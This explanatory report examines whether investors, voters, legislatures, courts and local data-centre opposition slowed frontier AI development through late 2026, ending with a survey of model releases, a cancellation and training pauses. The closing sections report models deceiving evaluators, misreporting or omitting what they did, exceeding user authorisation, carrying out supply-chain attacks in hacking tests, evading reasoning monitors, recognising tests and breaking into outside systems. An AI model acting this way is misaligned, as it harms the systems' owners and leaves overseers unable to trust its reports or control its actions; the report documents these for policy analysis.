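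A much larger fall came in October, when the chip index lost 11.4% in a single week, its worst since March 2025. CNA's *US chip stocks rise after steepest weekly selloff in months* attributes the drop to inflation and doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. Chip companies lost about $3.7 trillion in market value between 6 October and early November, according to a Yahoo Finance calculation in Hindustan Times' *Chip stocks rebound as Nvidia, AMD and Intel gain*. That is roughly seven times September's loss, though the two figures may cover different companies. Doubts about profit could slow AI more than the executives' warnings did, because developers need to raise money to build data centres.

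### OpenAI postpones its share offering

In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had work to do on safety and alignment, which means making AI do what people intend. Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that markets were not the reason for the delay. If so, OpenAI was putting off access to a great deal of money for the sake of safety.

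But OpenAI was already leaning towards a 2027 listing in June, a month before it disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, compared with $730 billion in the last private round. His advisers said he could wait until 2027 to get that valuation or list sooner at a lower one. They also worried about unstable markets and the fall in SpaceX's shares after it listed.

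In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would be public in 2027, possibly earlier. She added that the $122 billion raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Safety may have been the deciding factor for Altman in September, but the price is enough to explain the delay. With so much cash, OpenAI also lost little by waiting.

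### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic went ahead with its own offering. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic therefore treats public opinion as a risk to its business, at least after an accident.

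Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company plans to achieve recursive self-improvement (RSI) and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic also warned that AI which helps build its successors could advance faster than the company can test and safeguard it. Prospectuses routinely list many risks, but few companies include their central business plan among them.

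Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus, which investors could read before buying shares, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its models from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned investors such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

### The statement and the listing

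On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it had dropped its commitment to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. It also reported that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

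Investors do not seem to have cared much about the statement. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The statement probably came too late to affect the offer price, but people trading the next day could have known about it.

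After the statement, the shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the fall to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which led investors to sell AI shares generally.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AMD and other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). Several of these investors sell chips or computing power, so they would lose business if developers trained fewer models.

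Public shareholders have little say in how Anthropic is run. Their shares lack voting control, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026), and Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through a special class of share. Public shareholders therefore can't easily force Anthropic to speed up or slow down. They influence it mostly through the share price, which affects how cheaply it can raise more money. It will probably need to, since Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

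### The day Anthropic announced a training delay

On 30 November, Anthropic said it would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, adding about $190 billion to its market value. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) says the stock market rewarded the announcement, but also lists several other possible causes of the rise. A share price should respond mainly to news that investors did not already have, so it helps to ask how new each of these causes was.

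| Possible cause | How new it was on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Partly new: the prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, probably the same one |
| Purchases by index funds | Announced about ten days earlier, but due at the close that day |
| Expected announcement about encryption | New: Reuters reported it that day, after days of rumours |
| Rising share prices generally | New: the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45% |
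| Speculation about strong November revenue | Unclear |

Many funds hold every stock in an index, in the same proportions. MSCI, which compiles some of the most widely used indexes, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading, so these funds had to buy its shares regardless of what they thought of the company or its training schedule. About 376 million shares changed hands, 27% more than average, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. But other investors had known about the purchases in advance and could have bought earlier. Joining an index doesn't guarantee a rise either. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it entered the Nasdaq 100.

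Economists who study the effect of news on a share first subtract what the wider market would explain:

$$\text{abnormal return} = R - \beta R_m$$

Here $R$ is the share's change, $R_m$ is the market's change, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so nobody could estimate their $\beta$ well. With a $\beta$ of 1 the unexplained rise is 14.4 points, and with a $\beta$ of 2 it is 13 points. The market's rise therefore explains little of the share's rise, but the formula cannot show how much each of the other causes contributed. The shares had also risen about 11% on the previous trading day, before Anthropic announced the delay.

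Even so, the rise shows that investors did not think the delay a disaster, unless the other news was worth even more than 13 or 14 points. techtrenches.dev, which is very critical of Anthropic, likewise concludes that the market did not treat the six-week delay as a cost. But this doesn't show that investors rewarded caution, and MarketBeat listed the delay among the negative news about the company. 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) says that Amodei's safety proposals eased some investors' worries, though it also mentions index purchases and favourable analyst ratings.

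Investors could also have liked the delay for selfish reasons. One of its purposes was to make the company's models harder to steal, and those models are most of what shareholders own. Comparing share prices in the minutes after the announcement with those in the minutes after the Reuters report would give better evidence than the whole day's change.

### What the money rewarded

Customers mostly paid for better models. Anthropic's sales grew fastest when its models were ahead and more slowly when customers preferred a rival's, so it had a strong reason to keep improving them quickly. But it could clearly afford to hold Mythos back. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, even though it withheld Mythos from most customers for nearly the whole quarter. It might have sold even more without the restriction.

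*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* gives a more pessimistic account, in which Anthropic loosened its safety commitments step by step as its valuation rose. The company did drop its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, and investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion in November. But while its valuation rose 3.9 times, its quarterly revenue rose 3.6 times between the first and third quarters. Sales growth explains most of the increase in valuation without assuming that investors rewarded weaker commitments.

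Customers and investors therefore rewarded capability and growth, which usually require speed. They did not clearly reward caution, but they didn't punish it much when the delay lasted weeks or a few months. No leading developer has deliberately fallen a year behind, so nobody knows whether customers and investors would stay with one that did.

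## Elections, laws, courts and data-centre disputes, 2025 to 2026

Neither customers nor investors made the AI companies slow down in 2026, which leaves government. Voters can elect people who promise to regulate AI and press local councils to reject data centres. They did both in 2026, but so far only the objections to data centres have stopped anything.

### When public opinion changes policy

Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects policy, but they broadly agree that it matters more on issues people care about. *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (Burstein, 2003) reviewed the research and concluded that opinion has a substantial effect, which increases with salience and remains strong after allowing for interest groups and elites. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared 39 policies with opinion in each American state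 and found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, though more often on salient issues.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) thought ordinary voters had much less influence. They looked at 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy and found that average citizens' views had almost no effect after accounting for those of rich people and organised interests. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, so it is hard to tell whose views mattered. Whoever is right, the changes that a narrow majority wanted happened about 30% of the time, and those that 80% wanted happened only about 43% of the time.

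One reason is that American government makes it much easier to stop a law than to pass one. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) tracked 98 policy issues in Washington and found only a weak link between resources and winning, largely because the status quo usually survived. Culpepper (2011) argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* that companies do best on issues few voters follow, and lose much of that advantage once voters pay attention.

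Based on this research, a national law to slow AI development would probably fail even with 70% support, especially while few people vote on the issue. Voters would probably have more success when they want to prevent something and when the issue affects them directly.

Public opinion could also affect whether countries agree to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which presents the KU Leuven game-theory model, cites polls as one sign that fear of losing control of superintelligence is rising. But the players in that model are governments, so public fear changes the outcome only if governments respond to it.

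### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and child-safety groups had objected to it.

This was a heavy defeat for the technology companies that wanted the ban, but it is little evidence of whether senators cared how fast AI develops, because the objections were mostly about protecting children, artists and the powers of the states. The public's side was also easier to win, because states kept their powers if Congress did nothing.

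President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 said AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and called for a single national standard, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. The White House (2026) also proposed a national policy framework for AI, which had not been enacted by July 2026.

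### Whether a state law can delay a release

California passed the first state law on frontier models in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar but gives companies less time to report incidents.

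Neither law lets an official block a release. A company that has written its report can release the model the same day, whatever risks the report describes. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Legislators in both states had wanted stricter laws. A California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, without the ban. AI companies and investors had lobbied against both bills. This fits the research fairly well, since the public got AI safety laws but companies got rid of the ban, which could have held back a product.

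The federal government can take AI models off the market, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026 using export controls. But this power comes from national-security law, and officials can use it without asking what voters think.

### AI money in the midterms

Two networks of campaign groups fought over AI regulation in the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules, while Public First, backed partly by Anthropic, wants stricter ones. Much of the dispute is over whether federal law should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

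Both Leading the Future and Public First could claim to have won the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway.

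Close races are a better test, and the industry did badly in them. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the spending of AI and cryptocurrency groups together. The side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. They spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones. The total includes a lot of cryptocurrency money, so it's unclear how badly the AI groups would have done on their own.

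The most direct contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's frontier-model law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. NDTV Profit reports that the win cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation from Brockman, who dropped it because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

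*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October AI groups were changing tactics because of a bipartisan backlash. Some of the candidates they had backed were also changing their positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. His move towards voters' views despite the industry's support is good evidence that the issue has come to matter more to voters.

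### Whether AI moved votes

Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says voters' anger over data centres helped them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) names several winners who campaigned on the subject, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas.

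The exit polls offer some support for this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, and most opponents voted for Democrats. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

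But people who disliked data centres may already have been planning to vote for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so for them the issue did not outweigh party. CBS News (2026) attributed the overall result to the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump, and gave AI little weight. Democrats also did well almost everywhere, which makes it hard to credit any one message. South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, voted out a Republican senator whom AI groups had spent millions supporting, but the national swing was so strong that the senator might have lost even without their involvement.

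A better test would compare places that had a dispute over a data centre with otherwise similar places that didn't. If Democrats gained several points more in the places with a dispute, AI probably changed votes. Without that comparison, the evidence suggests that AI helped some Democrats, but not that it decided a race. The exit polls also don't show that people voted for slower AI development. Pollsters asked about data centres and harm to society, and a voter could worry about both without wanting AI to develop more slowly.

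The new Congress first meets in January 2027, too late to have affected any release in 2026. A regulation bill will need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that the group's opponents will need a broad coalition. Democratic committee chairs can investigate without one, and Senator Ed Markey has promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Congress could learn a lot about unreleased models that way, even if it passes no legislation.

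### From "hoax" to a White House accord

On 14 September Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. On 29 September he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

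The accord asks each company for what it calls four layers of controls and audits. It set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. The dates in the table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

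| What each company should have | Dates agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and use, for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
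| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is entirely voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, no penalties and no federal agency supervising it. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. The accord also doesn't name an auditor or, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, set a common way of testing models, so each company can largely decide how strict its audit will be.

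Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the commitment by punishing companies that break their public promises. The commission already acts against businesses that deceive their customers, which might include a company that announced an audit and never held one. It would be harder to show that a company had broken a vague promise, such as having "robust" controls.

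The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could double the speed at which it trains new models and still comply, as long as the controls, team, auditor and committee were in place. If an auditor found that the controls did not work, the company would have to fix them, but the accord does not require it to stop training or hold back a model in the meantime. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

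The accord also added little to what the two leading companies had already promised. Amodei and Altman had said in September that outside evaluators would work inside their companies, with more access than the accord requires. The accord matters more for Google, Meta and Musk's company, which had made no such commitment.

Trump's change of tone came five weeks before the elections, when a president might well want to show worried voters that he was doing something. But most voters had thought AI was moving too fast long before he called the danger a hoax. Two things were new in September: the heads of the companies were asking for a slower pace, and their models kept breaking into other people's systems, which the accord specifically mentions. The accord bound nobody, so it was also an easy way to respond without regulating. In mid-November, Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants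 to freeze new models* still described Trump as encouraging companies to police themselves, though open to more guardrails.

### Asking judges to stop development

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, after prosecutors found that the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University had used ChatGPT. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, September 2026).

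On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary order against OpenAI. Most of the requests concern ChatGPT, such as keeping minors in the state from using it. A much broader request would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). This covers training as well as release, so OpenAI would need the safeguards and approval even for a model that only its own researchers used.

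Uthmeier used the executives' own warnings in his argument. The companies say they cannot slow down unless government forces them to, so he told the court that Florida was "answering your cry for help". His motion also quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can control them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. Executives who warn of danger to influence policy may therefore be supplying evidence against their own companies.

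OpenAI paused training its most capable models on 25 September, three days before Florida filed the motion, so the motion cannot have caused that pause. If the judge grants the order, OpenAI would need an outsider's permission to train new models. But the consumer law that Florida relies on provides for orders that apply "throughout the state", and OpenAI does not need to train its models in Florida.

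Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, saying ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They also asked courts to bar the company from developing models that improve themselves, known as recursive self-improvement (RSI), unless it can make sure those models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The lawsuits are otherwise mostly about chatbots and vulnerable people.

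On 12 November, in San Francisco, Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed the broadest suit, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the non-profits asked for an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. The non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

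A private plaintiff can sue under that law only if it has lost money or property. This is probably why the non-profits say the companies forced them to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court has accepted before. The court hearing the case would still have to decide whether an unfair-business law is a proper basis for halting an entire field of research.

An order in those terms would also fix the companies in their current positions. Meta could not build a model as good as Anthropic's, because such a model would be more capable than Meta's own best. Companies outside the suit, including Amazon and every Chinese developer, could keep developing more capable models.

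Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, and nobody seems to have reported a ruling on it or on the San Francisco suit by early December. None of these cases had delayed a model's release by then. Public opinion may have encouraged these cases, since attorneys general generally have to win elections and advocacy groups need supporters. But judges have to decide them on the law and the evidence rather than on polls.

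### How many data centres the opposition has stopped

Residents who oppose data centres have had more success. In an August 2026 poll by the news organisation Heatmap and Embold Research, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near where they lived. A year earlier they had been roughly evenly split. In November, voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data-centre development.

Two groups count the projects affected:

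| Period in 2026 | Source | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Data Center Watch | 75 projects blocked or delayed | about $130 billion |
| April to June | Data Center Watch | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| January to September | Heatmap | Projects cancelled after sustained local opposition | at least $260 billion |
| July to September alone | Heatmap | The same | about $130 billion |

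The figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Data Center Watch found disruption fell by almost half in the spring, while Heatmap says cancellations were speeding up by the autumn. Both could be right, because a project that residents delay in March may not be cancelled until August.

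To work out what share of planned capacity Heatmap's $260 billion represents, we would need the value of all planned projects, which is hard to know because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The $260 billion is about a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The $800 billion covers one year and includes buildings already under construction, while a developer might have spent the money for a cancelled project over many years.

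Heatmap also found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Some of these would have failed anyway, since developers often propose more sites than they can finance or connect to the grid. Measuring the effect of the opposition would require knowing how many unopposed projects also failed.

Despite these doubts, opposition to data centres has clearly changed decisions. This is because developers usually need permission to build, so a project stalls if the council does nothing, whereas voters who want to slow AI need Congress to act. The harm from a data centre is also local and easy to see, which makes it easier to organise against. Data Center Watch has counted 843 opposition groups, in every state but Hawaii.

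State governments have also started to respond. Early in 2026, legislators in 14 states proposed moratoriums on new data centres, with support from both parties, and Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban them. By October, moratoriums in Texas and New York were holding up projects. Trump said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", but the president does not issue building permits for data centres.

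### Power bills and superintelligence

Residents mostly object to data centres' noise and their use of land, electricity and water. These complaints would apply equally to data centres not used for AI, and they have practical remedies. Meta agreed to pay for power at a huge site in Louisiana, and the local electricity company claims this will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Some developers build their own gas-fired power plants to reduce demand on the grid, though neighbours then complain about the pollution.

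An electricity discount wouldn't satisfy someone who fears superintelligence. Neither would moving the data centre to another county, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if a company trained it there. The move could satisfy a resident whose concern is noise.

Some people surely have both objections. A person who thinks AI will take their job has less reason to tolerate the noise of a data centre next door, and local hearings are one of the few places where opponents of AI can defeat an AI company. But the 75% who oppose a data centre nearby cannot all be counted as opponents of superintelligence, or even of a fast pace, so adding the two groups together would exaggerate support for a slowdown.

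### Whether data-centre opposition has slowed a model

No leading developer seems to have blamed a late or cancelled model on local opposition. The companies trained their 2026 models in data centres that were already running, and most of the cancelled projects would have opened later. Any effect on model releases will probably appear in 2027 or later.

It might be smaller than the sums of money suggest. If a company's computing power doubles every $T$ months and opposition costs it a share $f$ of what it would otherwise have had, it reaches any given level later by

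$$\text{delay} = T \log_2 \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If a company's computing power doubles every year and opposition removes a fifth of it, the delay is about four months ($12 \times \log_2 1.25 \approx 3.9$). Losing a third would cause a delay of about seven months. If computing power doubled every six months, both delays would be half as long. These estimates assume that the company cannot replace the lost computing power, but companies can build where there is less opposition, rent computing power from others or go abroad, as Anthropic has told investors it is doing.

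A shortage could also delay a general release without slowing research much, because a company with too few chips might limit customers' access or raise prices while keeping its own researchers fully supplied.

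## September to December 2026: what the companies released, delayed and cancelled

In the twelve weeks after Amodei's essay of 12 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched new models nine times between them. OpenAI also cancelled one release and paused some of its training, and Anthropic put off training its next model.

### The releases

| Date (2026) | Company | Model | Who could use it |
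|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Everyone (Fable); vetted partners (Mythos) |
| Early summer | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Approved partners at first |
| June (planned) | Google | Gemini 3.5 Pro | Nobody: never released |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Everyone |
| Early September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | A few organisations, then paying subscribers |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Everyone |
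| Week of 21 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | General release |
| About 30 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | General release |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Selected cyber defenders; everyone from 13 October |
| October (planned) | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody: cancelled on 28 September |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cyber defenders at first |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Everyone (Fable); vetted users (Mythos) |
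| By 13 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Everyone, including free users |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Paying subscribers and developers |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | Paying subscribers and developers |

Google's own pages confirm both dates for Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, and it opened to the public 13 days later. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) dates GPT-6.2 to 17 November, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dates the autumn Claude models. Raschka places Fable 5.1 93 days before 3 December, which is 1 September. The same calculation gives the right date for Fable 5.

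The list probably misses some smaller models from the summer, so counting every launch would exaggerate any speed-up. A fairer comparison includes only each company's most capable line of models: Fable, Astra and, for Google, Argon and then Carbon.

| Company | Gap that ended before 12 September | Gap that included 12 September | Gap that began after 12 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 84 days (Fable 5 to 5.1) | 69 days (Fable 5.1 to 5.2) | Unfinished: 26 days by 5 December |
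| OpenAI | Uncertain: no firm date for GPT-5.6 | 67 to 76 days (GPT-6 Astra to 6.2 Astra) | Unfinished: 18 days |
| Google | None | More than 121 days (ending with Argon) | 28 days (Argon to Carbon), then 38 unfinished |

Anthropic's gap got shorter, and Google launched two top models in four weeks after launching none all summer. Google was partly catching up. In May it had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but in July it would say only that it was still testing the model, according to Mynavi News' *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026). Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* concludes that Google chose to concentrate on Gemini 4 instead.

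Only one of these gaps both began and ended after 12 September, so there is nothing to average. Suppose a company launches top models at random, once every twelve weeks on average. The chance of $k$ launches in a period where we expect $\lambda$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

If a company launches an average of one top model every twelve weeks ($\lambda = 1$), the chance of exactly one launch in that time is 37%. If it halved its pace ($\lambda = 0.5$), the chance would still be 30%. Anthropic and OpenAI each launched one top model in the period, which is almost as likely at half the pace as at the full pace. Real launches are more regular than random ones because companies plan them, but they also lag behind decisions. A model released in November had been in training for months, so a slowdown that began in September would mostly show up in 2027.

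### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, inside ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes that this was the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

GPT-6.1 Astra had failed OpenAI's internal tests in two ways. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, carrying on without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

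These failures may have come from the same change that made the model useful. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a job is done. An agent trained to push through obstacles may also try to get around a missing permission. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with respect for permissions.

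GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI was already selling, had shown similar behaviour. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it before release in simulated hacking exercises. In 29.2% of runs, it carried out a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after the instructions ruled out such targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds AISI's caveats that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off and that the model may have realised it was in a simulation.

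OpenAI released one model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions and, a few weeks later, cancelled another, GPT-6.1 Astra, for the same kind of fault. Astra was worse on deception, which may be enough to explain why OpenAI treated the two models differently. OpenAI may also have become stricter during September, when it was repeatedly disclosing break-ins. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists a Commerce Department website, an Australian health insurance system and a German coding forum among the places OpenAI's agents had reached.

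OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol that same week, so the cancellation was narrower than the headlines implied. It also kept GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, which had been expensive to pretrain, for later versions of GPT-6. It planned to correct the behaviour with reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for acting as its developer wants.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. It beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of long professional tasks and cost less than a third as much to run, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI also cut the price of input and output by 20%. Customers who would have received GPT-6.1 Astra in October waited 17 to 47 days longer for a model that was probably better.

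It is less clear that the new model was safer. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This is uncomfortably close to one of the faults behind GPT-6.1 Astra's failure. The new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading programs that monitor a model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground, because scores have stayed level while the model has become better at recognising the tests.

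GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. But people who wanted OpenAI to slow the approach to recursive self-improvement (RSI) got only a few weeks' delay before it released a model better suited to AI research than any it had sold before.

Because of the wait, OpenAI's best public model was behind for several weeks while the company was competing for business customers. By mid-November, Google's Carbon had passed GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of capability, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had passed it on some programming tests, Mynavi News reports.

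### OpenAI's two pauses in training

OpenAI paused training twice. In one pause, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. OpenAI said it wanted better security, isolation and monitoring, and the pause delayed GPT-6 Astra. Standart's report helps settle conflicting accounts of what OpenAI paused that summer.

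In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable systems, and any use of them with tools. Unlike a postponed release, this pause also hampered OpenAI's own researchers, who rely on such systems for their work.

The pause in training began on 25 September and lasted less than eight weeks, though OpenAI has not made its exact length clear. On 17 November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) called the pause brief but said training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut the models off from the internet.

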